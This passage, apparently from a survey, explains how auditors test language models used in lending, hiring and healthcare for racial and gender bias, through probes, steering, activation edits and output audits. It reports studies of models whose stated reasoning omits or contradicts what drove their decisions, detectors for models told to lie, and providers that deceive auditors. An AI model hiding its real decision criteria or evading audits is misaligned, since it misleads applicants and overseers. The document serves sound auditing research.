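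This suggests that the models were poor at describing their own behaviour, but the question was ambiguous. It asked for an input's impact "on the classification task", so a model might answer "positive" to mean that the input was useful. In their study that covered only loans, AlMarri and colleagues found a clearer mismatch. In Gemma's explanation, a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but according to SHAP, high ratios raised its predictions of repayment. The SHAP estimate could itself be wrong, so the next step would be to raise the ratio in real applications and see which way the predictions move.

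Some developers instead use one language model to explain another model's decisions. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash explained conventional credit models. When the prompt included the correct ranking of inputs by importance, the language models almost always reproduced the top ones. Without it, their rankings generally matched the correct one poorly, which is unsurprising because they had to guess how a different model worked.

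A language model can copy a list of feature attributions more easily than it can explain them accurately. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model the attributions for an applicant who wanted to borrow a year's income. Its explanation said that the applicant's age, income and business purpose increased the risk, although the attributions showed all three reducing it. It also omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. One case with one small model can't establish an error rate, but software can easily check the direction of each stated effect before a lender sends out an explanation.

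### Counterfactual explanations

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. Unlike a list of scores, this explanation shows her what she could change.

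The bank's promise may still mislead the applicant. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reaches the target, and the model might treat a 34-year-old differently. She will also assume that $15,000 is at least as good as $14,000, but a complex model might treat the higher amount less favorably. Günther and colleagues propose that the bank state which other changes would not affect the promise. A lender that uses a language model would also have to keep the same model and prompt, or check that the promise still holds after every update.

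A counterfactual is valid if the change to the file reverses the decision, and minimal if no smaller change would. An auditor can look for one by editing the file and rerunning the model. The auditor can also ask the model for one, but Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models' predictions often contradicted the counterfactuals they had written.

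Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both properties in seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000. In another, they used age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict heart disease. The researchers ran each model on every combination of inputs, so they knew where its decisions changed. They then asked it for a counterfactual for each case and tested that counterfactual in a new session.

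On the income task, an average of 97% of the counterfactuals were valid, but most changed far more than necessary. On the heart disease task, o3's counterfactuals were always valid but overshot the nearest effective change by an average of half the range of the data. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, validity on the income task fell to 36%, because the models usually changed too little. With that prompt, they found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time across all tasks. An applicant who followed such advice might save more than she needed to, or reach the target and be refused again. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A lender can avoid the problem by rerunning the model before sending the advice.

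On its own, a valid counterfactual is weak evidence of whether a decision was fair. A bank might tell a rejected applicant only that a different balance would have got them the loan, when a different postcode or name might also have done so.

### Audit questions that attribution can answer

Attribution is most useful for deciding what to test. If the attribution score for a name or postcode is well above the variation between repeated calculations, the auditor has good reason to test it with a paired-case experiment. Swapping one real name for another avoids the broken text that deleting words produces, and the experiment measures changes in decisions, which are easier to interpret than shares of a score.

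SHAP can also help explain a gap between groups. Each applicant's SHAP values add up to their score minus the same baseline, so the gap in average scores is the sum of the gaps in each input's average SHAP value. If white applicants score 0.06 higher than Black applicants on average, the auditor might find that income accounts for 0.04 and the postcode for 0.02. The split depends on how the method divides credit between correlated inputs, but it gives the auditor a reason to check whether the postcode predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect. Attribution can't answer that question because it only describes how the model uses an input.

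For a short, structured prompt, the auditor can avoid much of the arbitrariness by treating each fact as one input. The mortgage prompt that Agarwal and colleagues used contained eight facts, so there are only 256 combinations, few enough for an exact calculation. The auditor could replace facts with those from another real application instead of deleting them, then repeat the calculation with several other applications to see whether the ranking of the facts holds. A high value for the neighbourhood's minority share would still need a paired test, and a low value wouldn't rule out bias through the other seven facts.

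## Looking for unfair criteria inside the model

An auditor with internal access can study a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its answer. The auditor can gather increasingly strong evidence by detecting that the activations encode race or sex, then locating where, and finally altering the encoding to see whether decisions change.

Activations often encode race or sex even when a model's decisions are fair, so only the last step, altering the encoding, can show that the model uses this information. Such alterations removed most of the bias in a hiring test and pointed to a gender gap in credit scoring that a simpler test had missed. But some researchers have drawn strong conclusions from alterations far larger than any real applicant would cause.

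### Detecting race or sex

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. The auditor runs the model on files from applicants of known race and records the activations $h$ at one layer, which is one stage of the model's computation. The auditor then fits the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ in

$$P(\text{Black}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}.$$

If the probe predicts race well on new files, the activations contain information about race. This result is easy to get, because a model that reads the name Lakisha has to represent it somehow. Its activations will differ from those for Emily even if the name has no effect on the decision.

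In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found that Mistral 7B encoded differences between demographic groups but made little use of them when predicting how Americans would answer opinion surveys. In parts of the model, the differences between groups' activations correlated with the real differences in their opinions, at up to 0.63. But replacing the person's entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their distance from the real answers.

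A probe can also rely on different information than the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both measures flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

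How an auditor trains a probe affects whether it finds a pattern that influences the model's answers. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested probes for people's birth years in Llama 2 7B, where earlier research had found a pattern of activations that changes the answer. If a probe finds a different pattern that has no effect, the probe is therefore at fault. Probes trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, tended to find patterns that had no effect.

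A probe's failure to find a demographic attribute is also weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.70 for a probe on text in which about seven in ten sentences mentioned no demographic attribute. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The same probe on the same model scored 0.55 on 100 sentences with even fewer clues. Loan files and medical notes also contain few explicit clues, so an auditor needs a large sample before concluding that a model doesn't encode race.

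### Locating race in simulated mortgage decisions

Cook and Kazinnik (2025) took all three steps on one lending task in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants with realistic incomes, debts, ages and credit scores, and asked five open models from 2024 what interest rate to offer each one. Every applicant appeared once as Black and once as white.

All five models charged the Black versions more on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Cook and Kazinnik compare these gaps with the 6.5 basis points that earlier research found in real loans after adjusting for similar factors. Four of the five models had a larger gap than that. The largest, in Llama 3.1 70B, is close to the 35 basis points that Bowen and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo.

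The direction of the racial gap was less consistent when the prompt gave only a credit score and the applicant's race. Four models then charged Black applicants 10 to 59 basis points more, but Command R charged white applicants 97 basis points more. With a full application, Command R charged Black applicants 23 basis points more, so an audit using only the shorter prompt would have gotten the direction of its bias wrong.

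To find how the models represent race, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white" in place of "Black". At every layer, they subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, which left only what changing the race had altered. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, and an auditor can score any new text by how strongly its activations match that pattern.

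In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the race pattern was strongest in the last few layers. The pattern was also strong in some very early layers when the task was to set an interest rate. Cook and Kazinnik suggest that race plays a more basic part in setting rates than in approving loans. That is possible, but the measurements show only where the model encodes race, not how it uses that information.

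The same measurements helped identify a proxy. When the researchers replaced the applicant's race with a university, either the historically Black Howard University or the mostly white Brigham Young University (BYU), the race score peaked at the university's name and stayed near zero elsewhere. The interest gap shrank to between 1 and 16 basis points. Some of it may reflect religion, since nearly all BYU students are Latter-day Saints. Comparing Howard with a secular university would have been a cleaner test.

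Race may be harder to locate in a model than gender. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Copying activations from a single layer changed the gender of the patients in a model's invented cases more effectively than their race. Copying several neighbouring layers together worked better for race, so an auditor who examines one layer at a time could miss the model's representation of race.

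### Control vectors

Cook and Kazinnik then used the race direction as a control vector, a fixed pattern that software adds to a model's activations while it runs. If $v$ is the direction at one layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength, the activations $h$ become

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

They tried strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 and kept whichever gave the smallest average gap between the Black and white versions. The table shows that average in basis points, counting gaps in either direction as positive.

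| Model | Race stated: before | After | University: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 17.4 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 9.8 |

Across these tests and the bare-prompt ones, control vectors cut the gap by about a third on average and roughly 70% at best. In every test, some applicants still got different rates.

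These figures probably overstate what a lender would achieve, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength and measured the improvement on the same 197 applicants. Zero was one of the strengths they tried, so the average gap could not have grown. Testing the chosen strength on new applicants would give a more realistic estimate.

The method also raises a legal problem, because the researchers altered the activations for only one racial group. A lender that copied it would need to know each applicant's race and would process Black and white applicants differently, which looks like disparate treatment even if the aim is to equalise interest rates.

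### Realistic details in a hiring test

An edit that treats every applicant the same way avoids that difficulty. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) develops one for hiring. Hiring differs from lending, but in both tasks the model reads a file and answers yes or no.

Researchers gave models real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fairness in hiring.

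The instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained little else. All four open models had gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about culture from the company's careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points.

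The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's page contained language about diversity, but removing it made little difference.

Asking the three commercial models for a short written rationale before the answer removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any rationale from the settings with significant gaps. Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. In one pair, Claude accepted Tamika Williams because her military and government skills were transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked modern technology experience.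 Some of the 63 changes may be noise, but Claude chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often overall and never gave race or gender as a factor in its reasoning.

### Editing race and gender out of the activations

To edit the four open models, Karvonen and Marks first ran them on invented scenarios that differed only in the person's race or gender. For each attribute and each layer, they then did the following:

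1. Average the activations for each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$ (for example, for white and Black names).
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by its standard deviation $\sigma$ so that highly variable activations don't dominate. A tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Rescale the result to length 1:

$$\tilde d=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde d}{\|\tilde d\|}.$$

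3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

$$b=\tfrac12\left(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u\right).$$

4. While the model reads a résumé, move its activations $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

Suppose white names average 3 along the race direction and Black names average 1, so the midpoint is 2. A résumé that measures 3.3 moves down by 1.3 and one that measures 0.8 moves up by 1.2, so both end at 2. Everything at right angles to the race direction stays the same. The software makes this edit at every layer and every word fragment, for race and gender together, and needs no information about who the candidate is.

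The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the résumé listed membership of a college's alumni network instead of a name. Before the edit, the models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The race direction came from different texts that didn't rely on colleges, so this result is good evidence that the direction captured something broader than particular names.

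Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure any loss of general ability. The table also shows the share of candidates each model chose to interview when the prompt contained realistic details.

| Model | MMLU before | After | Interviewed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
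| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Judging by exam scores, the edit made most models only slightly less capable, but the change in Gemma 3 12B's interview rate is more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point gap by raising the interview rate for white candidates to the rate for Black candidates would add only 6 points to the average, and this model's average rose by 13.5 points. The edit probably changed the model's standards in other ways too. A lender that made a similar edit would need to check default rates as well as racial gaps.

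### Steering as an audit test

Instead of removing an attribute from the activations, an auditor can vary it and measure how the decision responds. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, did this with four small models that rated 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. They left gender out of the prompt, removed any trace of it along the gender direction $v$, and then added a chosen amount back:

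$$h'=h-\left[(h-\bar h_0)\cdot\hat v\right]\hat v+\lambda v.$$

Here $\bar h_0$ is the average activation for gender-neutral text, and $\hat v$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1. The strength $\lambda$ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The slope of the model's answer against $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the answer is to gender.

The table shows how many percentage points more likely each model was to rate men as bad risks. The two steering results come from gender directions built from different texts. The last column uses names that parents in the United States gave to only one sex.

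| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1, 4.8 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.4, 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2, 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on finance | 3.7, 2.2 | −1.1 | 1.8 |

An audit that only changed the stated gender would have found almost nothing in Llama 3.1. Steering suggested a substantial gap, and the test with names confirmed it without access to the model's internals. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering reveals real risks that simple input tests miss. The sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable, though, because the slope depends on how the researchers scaled $v$.

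The result with names should also be interpreted cautiously. When the researchers added names for which up to 10% of bearers are of the other sex, Llama's gap fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. This fall is surprisingly steep, because people would still recognise most of those names as male or female. Names given to only one sex may differ in other ways. For example, they may be rarer, or they may be more common among immigrants.

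Steering can also disturb information that should affect a decision. Cyberey and colleagues checked for this by calculating how much of the variation in the model's ratings each permitted input explained. For Llama, credit history explained 33% without steering and 34% with it. The shares for the most important inputs moved by at most 1 percentage point in every model, while adding names moved them by up to 7. On medical exam questions, both steering and ordinary tests found gaps below 1 point in most models, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere.

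### Fair decisions from a model that encodes race

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) argue in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that a model can pass an output test and still contain a dangerous racial bias. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with white-sounding names and 27.1% of those with Black-sounding names. Its decision differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white-sounding name in 12 and the Black-sounding name in 10. The 95% interval for the gap in approval rates runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, which is good evidence that these names had little effect.

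The average difference between the model's activations for Black and white versions of the applications grew from layer to layer, then nearly vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 applications that the model had approved under white names. At the highest strength, adding it in some middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Subtracting it had little effect on applications with Black names. In Qwen2.5 14B, this steering instead worked best on decisions about applicants with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, it mostly made the answers incoherent.

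They conclude that output tests are insufficient because fair decisions can hide a bias that someone could reactivate. The evidence for a hidden bias is weaker than it looks, because the strongest intervention changed the model's activations far more than any name would. It was 40 times the average difference in activations between Black and white names. That difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the intervention was about 40% of their size.

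Their placebo test also leaves room for doubt. Pushing the model along the difference between two sets of white names, or two sets of Black names, flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so the placebo pushes were apparently weaker as well as in a different direction. Random pushes of the same length would have been a better comparison. *CogBias* (2026) ran a similar check on directions for cognitive biases in Llama and Qwen. In all eight comparisons, the learned direction did not do significantly better than one at right angles to it.

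The answer format could also have affected Tripathy and Buckmann's results, because their prompt always used "A" for approve and "B" for deny. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model's preference for certain answer letters partly explained why steering gave erratic results. Swapping the letters would show whether steering changed the lending decision or only the choice of letter.

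Activation patching would be a more realistic test of whether the model uses race. The auditor would copy activations from the Black version of an application into the white version, so the change would be no larger than one a real name produces.

### A race feature in clinical notes

Tripathy and Buckmann found no race feature with the sparse autoencoders they tried on Gemma 3. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did find such a feature in two smaller Gemma 2 models. They trained a probe on hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, to predict whether a patient was Black or white. They then examined the feature that contributed most to its predictions.

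The feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. The researchers then strengthened it while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations.

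This shows that the models associate being Black with drugs and violence, which would concern a hospital. But strengthening the feature may have made the model treat the patient as a drug user or former prisoner as well as Black, so the effect of stating a patient's race alone could be much less than 51 points.

Removing race features helped much less in realistic tasks. When a model invented patients with cocaine abuse, removing a race feature cut the share who were Black from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. But when the models assessed real patient notes or decided whether to give pain relief, removing all the race features Ahsan and Wallace had identified changed the yes-or-no scores by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the racial gap in four of five such tests. The researchers suggest that in complex cases,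 the model's representation of race may be spread out and entangled with medical concepts.

### Mixed directions and leftover traces

Any direction built from names, dialects or other signals can be entangled with traits other than the one it is meant to capture. In AgentFairBench, volunteers judged many of the Black names to be lower in status than the white ones, so a direction based on such names could capture class as well as race. Cyberey and colleagues built race directions from two kinds of text for a simulated criminal trial. In a model trained on legal documents, steering towards "Black" raised convictions by 19.7 points with a direction based on dialect and by 4.6 points with one based on how people wrote about their racial identity. Part of the difference may come from scaling, since the directions came from different layers.

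An edit can also remove one trace of race and leave another. Karvonen and Marks divide by the standard deviation, so their edit generally leaves some difference between the two groups' average activations, and a probe might still tell the groups apart along another direction. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found a subtler trace in a smaller model trained on census data. After the researchers removed a demographic attribute, probes could barely predict it across the whole population (AUC of about 0.57), but among people with the same outcome, a probe could still reach 0.85. This can happen if, for example, a high activation indicates a woman among people who repay and a man among people who default. The two patterns cancel out overall, but a model could still use them.

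Removing all information about a patient's sex from a model isn't always desirable either, since sex is sometimes medically relevant to a triage decision. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) tries to reduce only a clinical model's misplaced reliance on features such as gender, but some errors caused by that reliance remain, and the paper recommends further validation before any hospital uses the method.

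### Other prompts and closed models

A direction that works in one setting may fail in another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a substantial share of inputs and was weaker when the instructions changed. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to edit race out of two small models, which halved the bias but transferred poorly between prompts. Their own edit transferred from invented scenarios to real résumés, which is encouraging, but they tested only two racial groups, two genders and one kind of job.

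Directions don't carry over between models, either. In *CogBias*, the directions for the same bias in Llama and Qwen were nearly unrelated. An auditor would have to build new directions for each model.

Outsiders can't look for unfair criteria inside a closed model. Karvonen and Marks found gaps between groups in the answers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but they could edit the internals of only the four open models they tested.

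## When outputs are enough and when internal access is needed

Whether an auditor needs to see inside a model depends on what the auditor is trying to prove. A lender that calls its model fair could mean any of four things:

1. The group gap is small. Across the lender's applicants, the model approves Black and white people at nearly the same rate.
2. A given signal doesn't affect the tested cases. Changing Emily to Lakisha in 3,000 particular files leaves the decisions the same.
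3. No unfair criterion operates on untested cases. No name, college or turn of phrase in a future file will lead the model to treat the applicant unfairly.
4. The audited model is the one that customers face.

An auditor can settle the claims about the group gap and the tested signal from outputs alone. Internal access can help with the claim about untested cases, but nobody can yet prove that claim for a large language model, even with full access. Internal access alone can't settle the claim about what customers face, because the model the auditor studies may not be the one used on customers.

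### What outputs can settle

An auditor can measure a group gap from the model's decisions alone, because the gap is the difference between two averages of those decisions. Suppose an auditor runs 5,000 randomly chosen applications from each of two groups through a lender's model, and the model approves 80% of one group and 79% of the other. The gap is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 2.6 points. Four times as many applications would halve the width of that interval.

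The applications used in an audit have to resemble the lender's real ones, because a model can have a small gap between groups on a public dataset and a large one among the lender's applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) discusses a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. These audits test for disparate impact, measured by selection rates, so Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything beyond the model's outputs and a realistic set of cases.

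A paired-case experiment can settle whether a signal affects the tested cases, but only for that signal, prompt and version of the model.

### Output access as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. Developers can use the same data or the same design and produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model shows how the system treats people. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query it. Querying reveals little about how the company built the model, and an auditor can repeat the same test after each update.

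Output access isn't always enough. Auditors can't tell from a model's answers what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and a finding of bias doesn't automatically give a rejected applicant a remedy.

Cen and Alur also show that an audit's verdict can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of up to 2 points, and the audit finds the 1-point gap described above, with a standard error of 0.8. If the regulator presumes that the lender complies, the lender passes, because the data don't show a gap above 2 points. If the regulator presumes the opposite, the lender has to rule out a gap that large, and it fails because

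$$1+1.645\times0.8\approx2.3>2.$$

With four times as many applications, the standard error falls to 0.4 and the left-hand side to about 1.7, so the lender passes. A lender presumed non-compliant therefore has a reason to supply more data, whereas one presumed compliant has a reason to supply as little as possible. Changing the presumption would probably help an auditor measure a group gap more than seeing the model's weights would.

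### The case for wider access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need much more than outputs, mainly because no finite number of queries can establish how a system will behave on every input without further assumptions. For example, a model might refuse anyone whose file mentions a particular religious charity. If one application in 10,000 mentions it, an audit of 10,000 random applications has a 37% chance of including no such file. Even if the audit included one, a single refusal wouldn't stand out.

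Casper and colleagues add that output tests depend on the auditor's guesses about what to test, and that a system can pass simple discrimination tests while its underlying reasoning is biased. An auditor with internal access can search more systematically, by calculating which changes to an input would most affect the answer, and can also check what information the model represents. They give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample answers.

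This argument works less well for lending. A lending model can encode an applicant's race without using it, and editing activations gives only partial evidence of whether race affects the decision. Much of the evidence for internal search methods also comes from image models and attempts to make chatbots break their safety rules, rather than from decisions about people. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to scale a thorough analysis of a model's internals. Internal access can therefore suggest criteria that nobody had thought to test, but it can't yet show that auditors have found them all.

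"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. This access has a better record of exposing unfair criteria than inspecting model weights. Massachusetts investigators had Earnest's written policies and internal messages when they alleged that its model penalised applicants from certain colleges. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias in a piece of health software because they knew it predicted costs rather than illness.

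### How much access, data and computing power help

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the value of internal access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could use and the auditor's size.

In the first task, the simulated auditors estimated the group gaps of 1,650 small classifiers using 4 to 100 queries. With reasonably large auditor networks, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while internal access cut it by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large network, the decisions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate. Real auditors can send thousands of queries, so internal access would probably help them even less.

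The second task was to detect falsified answers, where a dishonest developer received one query but reported the model's response to a different input. Simulated auditors that saw only the decision did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries they had. Seeing the model's raw score raised the average AUC by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Together, these gains brought the average AUC to about 0.69, better than chance but far from reliable.

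Both tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, not language models. The result for group gaps should still apply to language models, because it follows from the definition of a gap. The result for falsified answers is less certain to apply, because language models have many more layers and much longer inputs.

The third task did use four open language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights. The simulated auditors had to distinguish honest replies from lies that the models had been instructed to tell. From the text alone, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Access to one hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better (0.92) than auditors with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts (0.90).

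But the lie detectors transferred poorly. With full access and the most data, their average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, two of the models' detectors were no better than chance. An auditor who asks a lending model whether it considered religion therefore couldn't safely rely on a detector to judge the reply. The test counted a wrong reply as a lie only if the model otherwise got the answer right. A model that leaves religion out of its reasons may not meet that definition, because it may be unable to report what influenced its decision.

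### Whether customers get the audited model

Companies often know when a regulator is auditing them, so a dishonest provider could give the auditor different answers than it gives customers. This is separate from whether the model itself detects a test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how few answers a provider would need to change to hide a gap between groups. If an audit has 200 cases from each of two groups, each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so two changed answers can hide a 1-point gap.

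According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements on its platforms and deleted the ones those searches would reveal, instead of filtering out scams systematically. There is apparently no documented case of a lender, insurer or hospital deceiving an auditor in this way about a language model.

Customers can also get a different model from the one the auditor tested without anyone intending to deceive them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used software tools. It also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that made answers worse for weeks before anyone noticed.

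Cen and Alur argue that output tests are better suited to AI systems than to human staff, because people can misreport how they would decide. But they list manipulation by companies as an open problem. Wider access to the model doesn't solve it, because a company could give an auditor the complete weights of one model and use another for its customers.

An auditor can identify a model from its answers only when it differs greatly from the alternatives. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their compressed versions, which providers can use to save money. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The probabilities a model assigns to each fragment of text are more revealing, but some providers don't disclose them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification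 for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only what ordinary users see.

*CertClaim* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which a test that compares a service with one reference version reports a different model when an honest provider has only changed its settings.

A fairness audit may not need to identify the model. Where the law allows test applications, the auditor could submit the same paired cases through the channel customers use and compare the results with those of the official audit. If the gap in results between names is clearly larger in the customer channel, the official audit is unreliable, whatever the cause.

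### Concealed queries and independent reference data

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider first answers a large set of cases that both sides agreed on. The auditor then reads a random part of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching database entries without the owner learning which ones. The auditor also includes a few control cases whose real answers are already known, for example from the public service. A provider that wants to hide a gap has to change many more answers, which makes it more likely to change the answer to a control case and get caught.

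In simulations with conventional models, including one that predicted credit card defaults, concealment often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. That may be optimistic, because the calculation uses a number of changed answers that is enough to pass the audit, and fewer might also be enough. When one group was much smaller than the other, detection remained unlikely even with 50 control cases.

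Concealment is cheap for language models. Fetching an answer from a small database takes about a thousandth of a second, so most of the cost comes from the extra answers. In one example, the provider answers 2,000 cases for an audit of 400. Those 2,000 answers would cost about $4 at the price Morla and colleagues paid to test Haiku. But concealment can't stop a provider from using a different model for the whole set, and only the control cases would reveal that.

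An auditor can also check a provider's answers against independent data. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who has collected cases with known correct answers. The auditor becomes suspicious if the provider's answers are wrong more often than an honest model's would be. They prove that the data must stay private, because a provider that knew what the auditor expected could always appear both fair and honest.

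Even when an auditor had private data and 5,000 queries, a provider could still hide some unfairness in three of the four settings Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied, all with conventional models. The exception was an easy task, where an honest provider's model makes few mistakes, so false answers stand out. Repayment is hard to predict, so for loans the decisions that real customers received would be a better reference for checking the model's answers. The researchers also point out that a provider can change its model after a one-time audit.

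### Logged decisions

A lender could log every prompt, answer and model version, along with the random seed, which fixes the software's random choices. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could then rerun a sample of real decisions. The answers won't always match, even if the lender is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different outputs, because small rounding differences can change which fragment of text the model produces next.

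Their own method allows for such differences. With a shared seed, more than 98% of the text fragments matched when the provider ran the model honestly. When the provider used a heavily compressed model, the method detected the compression almost perfectly from 300 fragments. A one-word loan decision gives the auditor less evidence than ordinary text, so the auditor would probably have to combine many decisions.

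The provider needs no extra computation for this check. But the auditor needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use the method only on open models. The logs could also be false or incomplete, so an auditor should compare a sample of them with the letters applicants received.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

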